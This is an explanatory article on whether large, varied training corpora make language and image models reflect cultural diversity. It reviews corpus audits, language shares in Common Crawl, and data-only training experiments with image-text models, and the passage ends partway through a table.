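# Does a large and diverse training corpus make AI models reflect cultural diversity? The evidence on cultural bias in language and image models

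## The claim, and how a corpus becomes a model's output

Cultural bias in an AI model is a systematic tendency for its output to reflect the facts, customs, values or appearance of some societies at the expense of others. Researchers study it mainly in large language models, which generate text and power assistants such as ChatGPT, and in image generators, which make pictures from written requests. Both kinds of model learn from a training corpus, a collection of text or images that developers gather mostly from the web. Nearly everything a model can produce about a country comes from its training corpus, so many developers think that a larger and more varied corpus will reduce the bias by making the model represent more of the world.

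OpenAI stated the idea most plainly in *Our approach to data and AI* (2024), writing that the more varied the datasets, "the more diverse the models' knowledge, understanding, and languages become". It compared such a model to a person who has encountered many cultural perspectives. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave a similar reason for training on the public posts of adults in the European Union. Its *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) promised models that "better understand and reflect their cultures, languages and history", including dialects, local knowledge and the way each country uses sarcasm. In *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), a report on copyright, an Indian government committee likewise called for diverse training content so that AI systems do not represent "any single sect, region, or community". OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary*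 (2025) also appeals to the diversity of data in the copyright dispute.

These statements differ in strength. Meta wrote in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (2024), a year before its European launch, that its models would not accurately understand regional languages and cultures without Europeans' public posts. That makes varied data a necessary condition. OpenAI went further, promising that each gain in the variety of the data brings a gain in the variety of the model. The strongest version of the claim would be that varied data is enough. The reasoning is that a model learns by imitating its corpus, so if the corpus contains plenty of every culture's writing and pictures, the model will be able to draw on all of them.

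Few researchers dispute that a model can reflect a culture only if its training data covers that culture. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, makes this point in its subtitle, "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data". Researchers disagree about how much of what is in the data reaches the answer a user sees, and OpenAI's comparison with a well-travelled person leaves out the stages in between.

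### From crawl to finished product

Work on a language model usually starts with a crawl, in which automatic programs follow links and copy the pages they find. The largest public collection is Common Crawl, maintained by a non-profit organisation of the same name. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), it holds more than 300 billion web pages and grows by three to five billion a month. It includes languages such as Wolof and Zhuang, but English usually accounts for nearly half of a month's crawl. The crawl misses songs, rituals and family customs that nobody has written down online. Developers can fill some gaps through agreements. OpenAI, for example, lists a data partnership with the government of Iceland to help preserve the country's language.

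The next step is filtering, which removes a great deal of text. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* estimates that Common Crawl probably contains over 100 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a typical training set has between 200 billion and 20 trillion. Developers decide what to keep using quality filters, which can be automatic rules or classifiers. A classifier learns from examples of "good" text and scores each page by its resemblance to them. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) found that these examples regularly come from the same few sources, chiefly Wikipedia, books and popular online articles, and traced those sources to a small and socially privileged sample of writers. An accurate page of wedding advice in colloquial Nigerian English may score badly because of its style.

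What remains goes into pretraining. A language model reads a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and adjusts its internal numbers so that the token that did come next would have been more probable. An image model learns in a comparable way how pictures go with captions. The result is a base model, which can continue a document in many voices but does not yet behave like an assistant. Most cultural knowledge enters at this stage. Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025), in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way*, use the term "knowledge bias" for distortions that come from the pretraining data. (WEIRD is a psychologists' acronym for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations.)

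Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using far less data than pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or other models. If the examples about family life all assume a nuclear household, the assistant picks up that assumption. Much of the post-training data is mathematics and code, which have no cultural content. Sahu and colleagues found that explicit cultural content was far scarcer in widely used post-training datasets than in a web corpus.

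The model is then usually trained on ratings. People or AI systems compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Mihalcea and colleagues call the resulting tilt toward the raters' tastes "alignment bias". They cite a 2018 survey of Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, in which 75 percent of the workers were in the United States and 16 percent in India. Different people may rate today's assistants, but any unrepresentative group would bias a model in the same way. If three in four raters prefer one way of congratulating a bride, a single score fitted to their votes ranks that way higher for every user, including those who would have sided with the fourth rater.

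Developers can also shape the output when they build a model into a product. They place hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message, and can use them to make the model ask where the user lives or avoid assumptions about religion. Some image products also use a language model to expand the user's request before it reaches the image generator. With the same training corpus, "a wedding" may become a bride in a white gown outside a stone church, or a ceremony in Jaipur if the developer has instructed the language model to vary people and places.

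### Why scale might help, and why it might not

The argument for scale is that a larger corpus contains more examples of rare material. Suppose one web page in a million describes a particular wedding custom. A corpus of ten million pages would contain ten descriptions of it, probably too few for the model to learn much from. A corpus of ten billion pages would contain ten thousand, written by different people in different words, without anyone having to search for them.

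Proportions are another matter. If a thousand pages in every million describe a church wedding, the ratio stays at a thousand to one however far the crawl extends. Pretraining is sensitive to that ratio because it minimises the average error over the whole corpus. If one could sort the corpus by culture, the error would be a weighted sum,

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ,

where each L is the model's average error on one culture's text and each w is that culture's share of the corpus. A culture with a tiny share hardly moves the total, and a model with limited capacity gains more by getting slightly better at the common material. Larger models have room for both. But even a model that has learned the rare custom perfectly will, when a prompt leaves the culture open, tend to continue with what was common in the corpus, and a product that favours likely continuations can turn a 60 percent majority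 in the data into nearly every answer. Growth at constant proportions should therefore do more for what a model knows than for what it assumes.

The best-known argument against relying on size for diversity predates the current models. In the part of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that concerns data, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue that size does not guarantee diversity. They were writing when developers were building ever larger language models, mostly for English, and they called these models parrots because, in their view, the models string words together by probability without reference to meaning. To make their case about data, they trace the path of a text from its writer to the training set and examine who is left out along the way.

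According to Mihalcea and colleagues, 37 percent of the world's population has little or no internet access. *What's in the Box?* (2021), an early analysis of Common Crawl, describes the crawl as tilted towards younger English speakers in developed countries. Some people who do get online are driven off. Bender and her co-authors pointed to reports that Twitter was more likely to suspend accounts that received death threats than accounts that issued them.

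The choice of sites also shapes a corpus. OpenAI built the corpus for GPT-2, a 2019 language model, from pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and at least three had voted up. Among Reddit's American users, 67 percent were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. Surveys found that between 8.8 and 15 percent of Wikipedia's contributors were women or girls. Crawlers could easily miss blogs with few links in or out. Filtering then removed more text. C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, leaves out every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities, which, as an essay in the Princeton journal Startwords points out, also excludes discussion and criticism of those words. Because many words on such lists refer to sex, the filter probably also removed a good deal of writing by gay and transgender people.

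Each step favours much the same people, so a bigger crawl mostly collects more material from them, and the resulting corpus will, in the paper's phrase, "overrepresent hegemonic viewpoints". Bender and colleagues recommended that developers select and document their data instead of collecting everything on the web.

This argument relied on the demographics of websites, covered gender and age more than nationality, and did not compare a model trained on a broad corpus with one trained on a narrow corpus. It is also compatible with a good part of OpenAI's claim. Someone could agree with Bender and her co-authors that size does not bring diversity, and with OpenAI that diversity in the data brings diversity in the model. The two positions conflict in practice because the cheapest way to get variety is to crawl more of the same web. Developers are aware of this problem. Microsoft acknowledges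 in *Unlocking data to advance European commerce and culture* that most web content is in English and that much of it reflects an American perspective.

### Four meanings of "reflecting" a culture

Supporters and critics of the claim often have different outcomes in mind. There are at least four, and a wedding can illustrate each.

- Cultural knowledge is whether a model gets a culture's facts and customs right when someone asks about them. Asked why a Yoruba groom and his friends lie face down before the bride's family, a model with this knowledge explains that they are showing respect.
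- The cultural default is the culture that appears when the prompt names none. A user asks for a short story about a wedding, and the story has a white dress, a bouquet and a best man's speech.
- Value alignment with a population is how closely a model's answers to survey questions match the answers people in a country gave. If a survey asks whether parents should have a say in whom their children marry, researchers can put the same question to the model and compare its answers with those of Nigerians or Swedes.
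- Cultural portrayal is how a model depicts a culture once the prompt has named it. A user requests twenty pictures of a Nigerian wedding and gets the same couple in the same headgear twenty times, although the country has hundreds of ethnic groups and both Christian and Muslim ceremonies. Reducing a varied culture to a few markers in this way is called flattening.

Other researchers divide the field differently. Sahu and colleagues use four categories: knowledge, preference, dynamics and bias. A question about the Baisakh Purnima festival counts as knowledge, a remark expressing dismay at the Brexit vote as preference, and a request for tips on approaching strangers in America as dynamics, meaning the conduct of social life. Bias covers test questions that invite a stereotype. Knowledge is also in the list above, preference is close to value alignment, and bias overlaps with portrayal, but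 the cultural default has no obvious place in their scheme. *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (Pawar, Park and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 300 papers, uses "cultural awareness" to cover both knowledge and agreement with a group's views. Readers can easily mistake a result about one of these categories for a result about another.

A model's cultural knowledge and its default output depend on different things. Knowledge requires that the material occurred often enough in the corpus for the model to learn it. The default depends on the proportions of material in the corpus and on how post-training and hidden instructions have altered their effect, so a model can explain the Yoruba ceremony in detail and still set every story in a church unless prompted otherwise. Mihalcea and colleagues similarly distinguish models that lack cultural knowledge from models that fail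 to recognise when to apply it. They also imagine an eleven-year-old Romanian boy who asks an AI system for male role models and gets the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, on the grounds that he played a significant role in the country's history. That is historically correct, but the answer lacks the judgement almost any Romanian adult would have supplied.

Value alignment has an added difficulty because people within a population disagree. If 55 percent of a country's respondents answer yes to a question and a model outputs yes every time, it matches the majority but misrepresents the country. Success at value alignment also doesn't ensure that a model reflects a culture in other ways. A developer could tune a model to reproduce a country's survey percentages without adding any knowledge of how people there marry. A hidden instruction to vary the setting changes the model's default immediately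 but adds no knowledge, so where the model has little knowledge of a culture, the new settings are likely to be stereotypes.

### Country and language as stand-ins for culture

Most studies of these outcomes measure countries or languages and draw conclusions about cultures, for practical reasons. Opinion surveys report results by country, and software can quickly identify the language of a web page, but nobody has a dependable way to label a page by culture. Sahu and colleagues had three people tag samples of training data in seven language sets. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement on the type of cultural content ranged from 0.24 to 0.57. Agreement on the place a text was about ranged from 0.47 to 0.94, and was higher than agreement on culture in every set except Korean.

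Culture is harder to pin down partly because people leave much of its meaning unspoken. Pawar and colleagues, who use an anthropological definition of culture as actions, things and ideas seen in relation to one another, say this is true in many societies. Their example is the Japanese *haragei*, or "belly talk", communication that relies on what both parties already understand. Text in any language records this kind of communication poorly.

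Using language or place as a stand-in for culture also misleads in predictable ways. Either can group different cultures together. Spanish is spoken in both Madrid and La Paz, and Nigeria includes Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo speakers, who marry by different rites. Migrants and their children often belong to more than one culture. Sahu and colleagues call language alone an insufficient proxy for culture, since a model can be fluent in a language and still miss the norms of the people who speak it. The place labels in their study record the location a text is about, regardless of who wrote it, so a British travel writer's account of a Lagos wedding counts towards Nigeria just as the bride's own would.

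## What audits of training corpora find

An audit examines a corpus directly, before any model is trained on it. Nobody can read billions of pages, so researchers use software to label the text and then count the labels. A language detector compares the letters and words on a page with those of known languages and picks the closest match. To label places and cultural content, researchers can give a language model a sample of the text, a list of categories and some examples. People then label part of the sample by hand to check how closely the model's labels match theirs.

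### Language shares

Common Crawl uses a tool called CLD2 to detect the languages of the web pages it collects and publishes each language's share, counting only the main language of a page. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of models' skill in 30 languages, lists the shares in a March 2026 crawl beside each language's number of first- and second-language speakers. Six of the languages appear below, with the speakers also shown as a percentage of a world population of about 8.2 billion.

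| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of world population | Share of Common Crawl pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500+ | 18% | 41.06% |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 13% | 4.99% |
| Spanish | 560 | 7% | 4.66% |
| Arabic | 370 | 4.5% | 0.65% |
| German | 135 | 1.6% | 5.98% |
| Tamil | 85 | 1% | 0.049% |

English's share of pages is more than twice its share of speakers, and German's is almost four times, while Arabic's is about a seventh and Tamil's about a twentieth. CLD2 probably misses some pages in non-Latin scripts, so the shares for Arabic and Tamil may be slightly higher than the table shows. Wilson, Mair and colleagues report similar gaps in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). Hindi is missing from the M-GATE list. *Chitrakshara* (2026), which describes a dataset of Indian-language web pages, puts Hindi at about 0.2 percent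 of Common Crawl, apparently in older crawls where English made up 46 percent. More than 600 million people speak Hindi, according to *Bridging the Data Gap* (2026), a paper on summarising Hindi text.

A language's number of speakers is a poor guide to its number of pages in a crawl. Icelandic has about 370,000 speakers and makes up 0.038 percent of the March crawl, while Tagalog has 80 million speakers and makes up 0.010 percent. Both languages use the Latin alphabet, so the detector's trouble with other scripts cannot explain the difference. Burkert and colleagues point to the dominance of English on the Philippine web. A model may therefore be trained on a good deal of English text about Filipino life, which a count of Tagalog pages would miss.

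A language's share also depends on whether one counts pages or websites. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) compares two measurements from July 2026. English made up 40.6 percent of the pages in Common Crawl, but 49.6 percent of websites in a survey by the company W3Techs. For training a model, the pages a developer can download matter more than the number of websites. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64 percent of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data.

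English is even more dominant in the datasets that developers share with one another. Wilson and colleagues examined Hugging Face, the main public site for such datasets, where about 57,000 had a language label in December 2025. English-only datasets made up 57 percent of the volume, and multilingual datasets that include English made up another 30 percent. The labels covered 7,934 languages, but 96 percent of those languages appeared only in multilingual datasets.

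These shares predict how well models handle a language. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into each language and back, and a panel of AI judges compared the results with the originals. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl. Each tenfold increase in share therefore went with roughly the same improvement, so the same amount of added text should help a rare language much more than a common one. This supports using wider data to improve language skill, but it is weaker evidence about culture, because language is only a proxy for culture.

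### Detection errors, filters and missing voices

Language detectors' mistakes affect small languages most. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a test set for detectors covering 109 languages, came with examples of their errors on web text. One system labelled a reference to an English article about Nigerian states as Dagbani, a language of Ghana. A detector also mistook a French list of guest house ratings for Maltese. The March crawl had about 1,500 times as many French pages as Maltese ones. If a detector mistook one French page in a thousand for Maltese, the false Maltese pages would outnumber the real ones, and a developer who collected "Maltese" pages to make a corpus more diverse would be adding mostly French.

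Even correctly labelled text may come from a narrow group of writers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measures how many pages in FineWeb-2, a filtered multilingual corpus, come from state media outlets. These outlets supplied 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages, 8.3 percent of the Turkmen and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian. Russian and Chinese state media also publish a great deal, but so do other people writing in those languages, and the state media shares were only 1.0 and 0.2 percent. A model trained on FineWeb-2 would learn much of its Uyghur from government outlets, and adding more Uyghur text would reduce that share only if the text came from other sources.

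Training corpora similarly underrepresent everyday speech. In *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (2026), Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues note that most training data for language models is in the formal variety of a language, which in much of India differs sharply from what people speak. Kannada speakers in Bengaluru call money *duddu*, while those in Dharwad call it *rokka*. A language detector labels both as Kannada, so an audit by language cannot show whether one of them is missing.

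Some text never reaches the corpus that auditors examine. Common Crawl prioritises addresses partly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site is to the core of the web's network of links, so it is more likely to miss the poorly linked blogs that Bender and colleagues mentioned. Since December 2024 it has asked speakers of languages other than English to submit addresses that its crawler might miss.

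Quality filters then remove more text. The best-known test of their social effects is in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, the 2022 study that traced the texts used as examples of quality to a privileged group of writers. The study applied a filter like the one OpenAI had used for GPT-3 to articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter favoured articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Since all the articles came from student newspapers, the type of publication cannot account for the difference. But the test covered only English from the United States, so it establishes a bias between social groups there and only suggests what such a filter would do to English from Lagos or Manila.

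An audit of a finished corpus cannot measure this loss, because the removed text is gone. Measuring it would require labeling the pages before and after filtering and comparing the results. The largest audit of cultural content so far started from web pages that others had already cleaned.

### How much of the data is cultural

In their audit, *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu and colleagues used Command-A, a language model made by their own company, Cohere, to label 5.6 million items from ten public datasets. The model recorded each item's subject, the place it concerned, and what type of cultural content it had, if any. For items from post-training datasets, it also recorded the task the user wanted done. The table shows the share of items with any cultural content in seven of the datasets.

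| Dataset | What it contains | Items labelled | With cultural content |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Cleaned web pages for pretraining | 860,000 | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Examples for supervised fine-tuning | 1.51 million | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Prompts with AI ratings of the answers | 61,900 | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Worked reasoning problems | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| Aya | Examples written by volunteers | 134,000 | 68% |
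| PRISM | People's conversations with models, with their ratings | 8,000 | 50% |
| ShareLM | Users' everyday conversations with AI | 2.91 million | 24% |

The paper describes a consistent decline in cultural content from pretraining through the later stages. The share of cultural items does fall a lot overall, but it rises from 12 percent in the fine-tuning data (Dolci) to 18 percent in the ratings data (UltraFeedback). UltraFeedback has fewer cultural items than Dolci, about 11,000 against 182,000, only because it is a far smaller dataset. The comparison also uses just one dataset for each stage. Aya, another fine-tuning dataset, has a slightly higher share than the web pages, so post-training data can evidently contain a lot of cultural content if the people who write it aim for that.

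The cultural share drops mainly because the datasets cover different subjects. Mathematics accounts for 42 percent of the labelled items in Dolci and 89 percent in OpenThoughts, but less than 0.1 percent in CulturaX. Based on the paper's figures, an estimated 35 percent of Dolci would be cultural if each subject had the same cultural share as in CulturaX. The difference in subjects therefore explains somewhat more than half of the fall from 65 percent in CulturaX to 12 percent in Dolci. The rest comes from lower cultural shares within subjects. In the humanities and arts, for example, the share falls from 88 percent in CulturaX to 49 percent in Dolci and 36 percent in UltraFeedback.

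Some of that remaining fall may result from the method. Sahu and colleagues labelled whole web pages, up to 5,000 tokens long, but only the prompts in post-training data. A long page is more likely to mention a festival or a local dish than a one-line request is. They justify labelling prompts alone by assuming that any adequate answer to a cultural prompt will be cultural too. But these labels would miss cultural answers to prompts that aren't cultural. For example, a request for a story about a wedding names no culture, but an example answer with a white dress and a best man's speech teaches the model a cultural default.

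The definition of cultural content is also very broad. Under the instructions given to Command-A, a sum in rupees for the cost of an Indian wedding counts as cultural, and so does any request to translate a passage from Russian to Korean. As a result, 95 percent of translation prompts count as cultural, and adding translation exercises could raise a dataset's score even if they contained nothing about how people live.

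People checked the labels on a sample of 100 prompts from Aya but on no web pages, so the 65 percent for CulturaX depends entirely on the model's labels. The human labellers often disagreed with one another about culture; the agreement scores reported earlier ranged from 0.24 to 0.57. On the same scale, Command-A's agreement with the majority of them ranged from 0.11 in Traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi, with English at 0.27. Some of the disagreement is probably about which type of cultural content a prompt has rather than whether it has any. Even so, better labelling would probably not eliminate the wide gap between 65 and 0.8 percent, though it might eliminate the difference between 12 and 18 percent.

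### Which places the data covers

Sahu and colleagues started with the English part of each dataset and added the other languages one at a time, from largest to smallest. The share of cultural content soon stopped rising, but the number of different places kept growing. A Kannada page may be no more likely than an English one to mention food or festivals, but those it mentions are more likely to be from Karnataka. This result favours OpenAI's claim, since a corpus in more languages does cover more of the world. The benefit depends on people having written the text in those languages. Developers often make multilingual mathematics data by translating English problems, which adds languages but no new places.

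The added places get little coverage. In both CulturaX and Dolci, a few countries account for much of the cultural content, and many places hardly appear. The 50 most frequent places in CulturaX include only one each in Africa, South America and North America.

India ranks first in both datasets, even though Indian languages make up a small share of the web. For CulturaX, the sampling probably explains much of this. The researchers took 100,000 documents in English and 10,000 in each of the other languages, so a language such as Tamil could count for as much as German. India also appears often in the English documents, where it accounts for 8 percent of the cultural items with a known place, compared with 18 percent for the United States and 4 percent for the United Kingdom. Because of the even sampling, both the ranking of places and the 65 percent figure describe a much more balanced collection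 than the full CulturaX dataset.

Places are represented just as unevenly within a single language. Spain accounts for 32 percent of the cultural items in Spanish and Mexico for 13 percent, although Mexico has more than twice as many people. In Portuguese, Brazil accounts for 74 percent and Portugal for 11 percent. No African country is among the top five for Portuguese, though Angola and Mozambique together have about 70 million inhabitants. A developer who doubled the Portuguese part of the corpus by collecting more of the same kind of text would mainly add material about Brazil. The items in Arabic are spread more evenly, with Egypt first at 19 percent.

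Sahu and colleagues expect little-covered places to be doubly hard for a model to learn about, because the few texts on them are often in languages that the model also handles poorly. An audit cannot confirm this, because it shows only what a model could have learned, not whether the model learned it or whether post-training later overwrote it. Audits also cover only public data. The makers of closed commercial models seldom document their corpora, so outsiders cannot tell whether those have the same gaps.

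### Two attempts to put the labels to use

Sahu and colleagues then used their labels to train models from the Tiny Aya family, which have 3.35 billion parameters, very small by current standards. For training data, they translated 50,000 English prompts from Dolci into 66 other languages, which gave 3.1 million examples.

In the first test, the researchers took a finished assistant, Tiny Aya Global, and trained it further on only the 15 percent of examples with cultural content. This should have helped if the only problem were a shortage of cultural material. They then tested the model on NormAd, which describes someone's behaviour in a named country and asks whether it is socially acceptable there, for instance whether a guest in Zimbabwe was right to bring her host a box of pastries. The model's score rose by 0.2 points, from 70.8. Its score fell by 0.8 points on BLEnD, a test of everyday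 knowledge about different countries, and by 5.0 points on a multilingual mathematics test.

The cultural examples had come from translated English prompts, so they added little new information about most of the world. The paper contrasts the result with earlier studies that had more success using data collected for its cultural content. The test is therefore evidence against filtering a general dataset for culture, but weaker evidence about the effect of original material from many countries.

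For the second test, the researchers kept all 3.1 million examples and added markers to each prompt and answer to label the culture, place, subject and so on. During training they removed the markers from half of the prompts but left some on the answers, so that the model would learn to infer the labels itself. They then compared a base model trained this way with one trained on the same examples without markers.

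| Test | What it measures | Without markers | Change with markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd | Social norms | 65.4 | +8.0 |
| BBQ | Resistance to stereotypes | 41.3 | +6.0 |
| BLEnD | Everyday cultural knowledge | 30.0 | −1.0 |
| Global MMLU | General knowledge | 44.9 | +2.3 |
| MGSM | Mathematics | 55.1 | 0.0 |

The NormAd gain in the table is less certain than it looks. It comes from questions in many languages that the model answered without reasoning first. With English questions, the gain was 2.8 points. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the markers lowered its score by 3.7 points in English and 3.9 points across languages. All the figures come from single training runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

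Both models were trained on the same examples, so any real improvements did not come from more diverse data. The markers may have made it easier for the model to connect a question with the country it was about. That would also fit the result on BLEnD, since identifying the country does not help a model that lacks the relevant fact.

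## Training experiments that change only the data

The most direct way to test OpenAI's claim is to train the same model more than once with the same amount of computation, changing only the data. Such experiments are expensive, and most of the large ones use models that match pictures with captions. Researchers at Google DeepMind ran two of them, and a team at Meta ran a third.

### How a model matches pictures with text

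An image-text matching model does not draw anything. It takes a picture and a piece of text and returns a score for how well they fit. The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP, and DeepMind's experiments used a close relative called SigLIP. One half of the model turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other half does the same for a text. During training, the model receives thousands of pictures at a time with the captions they had on the web, and it scores every picture against every caption. If the picture's list is x and the caption's list is y, the score is

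s = t(x · y) − b,

where x · y is large when the two lists resemble each other, and t and b are two further numbers that the model learns. The penalty is log(1 + e^(−s)) if the caption belongs to the picture and log(1 + e^s) if it does not. Training lowers the total penalty, so a picture and its own caption end up with similar lists.

To test such a model, researchers write one caption for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a stove" and "a photo of a bed", and check which caption the model scores highest for a given picture. This measures recognition, a visual form of cultural knowledge, but not what an image generator would draw when asked for a wedding.

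### English captions against captions from everywhere

When DeepMind ran the first experiment, developers usually kept only pictures with English captions. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this filtering in *No Filter*. They trained models on three versions of a large Google collection of captioned web pictures. One version kept only pictures with English captions, and another kept pictures with captions in any language. The third had the same pictures as the second, but with all the captions machine-translated into English, which helps separate the effect of more varied pictures from the effect of more languages. Every model saw 10 billion picture-caption pairs. The team trained three models on each version, from different random starting points, to see how much the results varied by chance.

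Four of the tests used pictures from many countries. The landmark test has 1,542 photographs of 884 landmarks in 84 countries. Dollar Street shows household items in 63 countries and records each household's monthly income. GeoDE has about 62,000 photographs of everyday objects from six world regions. For MaRVL, native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish chose the concepts and the pictures. The researchers also used ImageNet and COCO, two standard tests whose pictures come mostly from a few Western countries.

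| Test (accuracy, %) | English only | Worldwide, original languages | Worldwide, translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| MaRVL | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO, finding the caption for a picture | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |

Landmark recognition improved most, by the equivalent of 87 more correct identifications out of 1,542 photographs. A model trained only on English data mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for Toronto's CN Tower and the cathedral of São Paulo for a basilica in Montreal, while a model trained on worldwide data identified both correctly. On the other three geographic tests, the translated worldwide data raised scores by 1.0 to 1.7 points, a small gain, but more than chance would explain.

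Translation accounted for much of the improvement. With captions left in their original languages, the landmark gain was 2.3 points instead of 5.6, and the gains on Dollar Street and GeoDE were within the margin of error. The test labels were in English, so a model that had learned about the Milad Tower from Persian captions still had to connect it with an English name.

On Dollar Street, the gap between rich and poor households changed more than the average accuracy did. The English-only models recognised 62.4 percent of the items in the richest homes and 29.9 percent in the poorest, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated worldwide data, the gap was 27.4 points. Accuracy fell for pictures from North America and Europe and rose for those from Africa and South America.

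A developer who looked only at the standard tests would have missed the loss and concluded that the English filter improved the model, since ImageNet and COCO scores were both higher with it. Even on Crossmodal-3600, a multilingual test with 100 pictures from each of 36 language regions, the three kinds of model did not differ significantly when the captions were in English. Of the 100 pictures from the Arab world, 12 showed cars, and Pouget and colleagues concluded from looking through the pictures that tourists had probably taken most of the non-Western ones.

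The researchers also trained models on one kind of data and then the other, and the data used last evidently had an outsized effect. A model trained on translated worldwide data for the first five-sixths of its training and English data for the last sixth scored 70.3 percent on ImageNet, as good as English-only training, and 45.9 percent on landmarks. The final stretch of English removed more than half of the landmark gain. A model that switched from English to worldwide data for only the last third of training scored 49.2 percent on landmarks, almost the same as with worldwide data throughout, but only 68.4 percent on ImageNet.

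Other researchers have found similar gains with different data. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) describes an experiment that kept the best 30 percent of a pool of image-caption pairs from the web, choosing them either before or after translating all the captions into English. The model trained on the pairs chosen after translation did better on GeoDE in every region, and the largest gain, 5.5 percent, was for pictures from Africa.

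*MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, used a larger model and no translation. It compared English data with worldwide data, first at the same number of image-text pairs and then with more pairs.

| Training data | Pairs seen | Landmarks | Dollar Street | GeoDE | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 billion | 52.8% | 37.2% | 93.4% | 80.4% |
| Worldwide | 13 billion | 65.8% | 37.2% | 94.3% | 79.5% |
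| Worldwide | 29 billion | 69.0% | 37.9% | 93.4% | 81.3% |
| Everything except English | 17 billion | 68.6% | 35.7% | 91.7% | 71.4% |

Changing only the data raised landmark recognition by 13 points but did not change the Dollar Street score. One likely reason is that people post photographs of famous towers with the name in the caption, while few people anywhere photograph and label household objects such as cooking pots. Dollar Street scores are lower here than in DeepMind's work, even for Google's own models, so the two teams probably scored the test differently.

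The worldwide model lost 0.9 points on ImageNet, but it more than recovered the loss when the team increased training to 29 billion pairs, which kept the number of English pairs constant. A smaller model lost accuracy in English even with the extra training, probably because it had too little capacity.

Meta also filtered its web data. The team listed concepts in more than 300 languages, mostly from Wikipedia, and counted how often each one appeared in captions. It kept every image-caption pair that mentioned a rare concept and only a fraction of the pairs that mentioned only common ones, with a separate threshold for rarity in each language. In slides for a 2025 conference, Chuang and colleagues warned that training on the raw proportions of the web would produce a bad model.

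### From one billion pairs to 100 billion

Dropping the English filter changes the mix of the data. DeepMind's second experiment instead tested the effect of adding more data with the same mix. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, collected 100 billion pairs in all languages, removing only harmful images and personal information. They drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs from this set, then trained models of three sizes on each of the three datasets. Every model trained on 100 billion examples, which meant a hundred passes through the smallest dataset and one pass through the largest.

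Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs made no detectable difference on the standard Western-oriented tests (p = 0.9), but it did on the cultural tests (p = 0.002). The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the extra data had no effect. Wang and colleagues concluded that data on this scale is "vital for building truly inclusive multimodal systems".

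Three of the six cultural tests measure recognition, as before, and the other three measure geolocation, or identifying where a photograph was taken. To test geolocation, the researchers showed the image part of the model ten labelled photographs from each place, then fitted a simple classifier to sort new photographs by country or region. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from 10 billion to 100 billion training pairs.

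| Test | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geolocation: Dollar Street, country | +3.7 | +5.8 | +5.4 |
| Geolocation: GeoDE, country | +0.1 | +4.5 | +2.7 |
| Geolocation: GeoDE, region | +1.6 | +5.3 | +3.0 |
| Recognition: Dollar Street objects | +0.3 | −0.9 | +1.2 |
| Recognition: GeoDE objects | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Recognition: landmarks | +1.6 | +0.7 | +1.3 |

The average gain was 3.6 points for geolocation and 0.5 for recognition. The models had little room to improve on GeoDE, where they all already recognised more than 90 percent of the objects, but on Dollar Street they recognised only about half. Landmark recognition had already improved by 4 to 8 points when the dataset grew from 1 billion to 10 billion pairs, so most of the benefit came from that earlier increase.

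Wang and colleagues highlight the medium model's Dollar Street geolocation score, which rose from 35.9 to 41.7 percent. They attribute such gains partly to rare cultural concepts that only a very large dataset contains often enough. But a model could also locate a photograph by its plants, light or electrical sockets, so it can place a picture in Nigeria without recognising the ceremony in it.

The timing of the gain raises a further doubt. The researchers also tested the models partway through training. After 3 billion examples, a model with 10 billion pairs to draw on had not yet needed to repeat any of them. It should have done about as well as a model with 100 billion, because both had seen the same number of different pairs from the same mix. The table shows how far the model with 100 billion pairs was ahead, in points, on Dollar Street geolocation and on finding the right Telugu caption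 for a picture. (Telugu is a language of southern India.)

| Test and model size | After 3 billion examples | After 10 billion | After 33 billion | After 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
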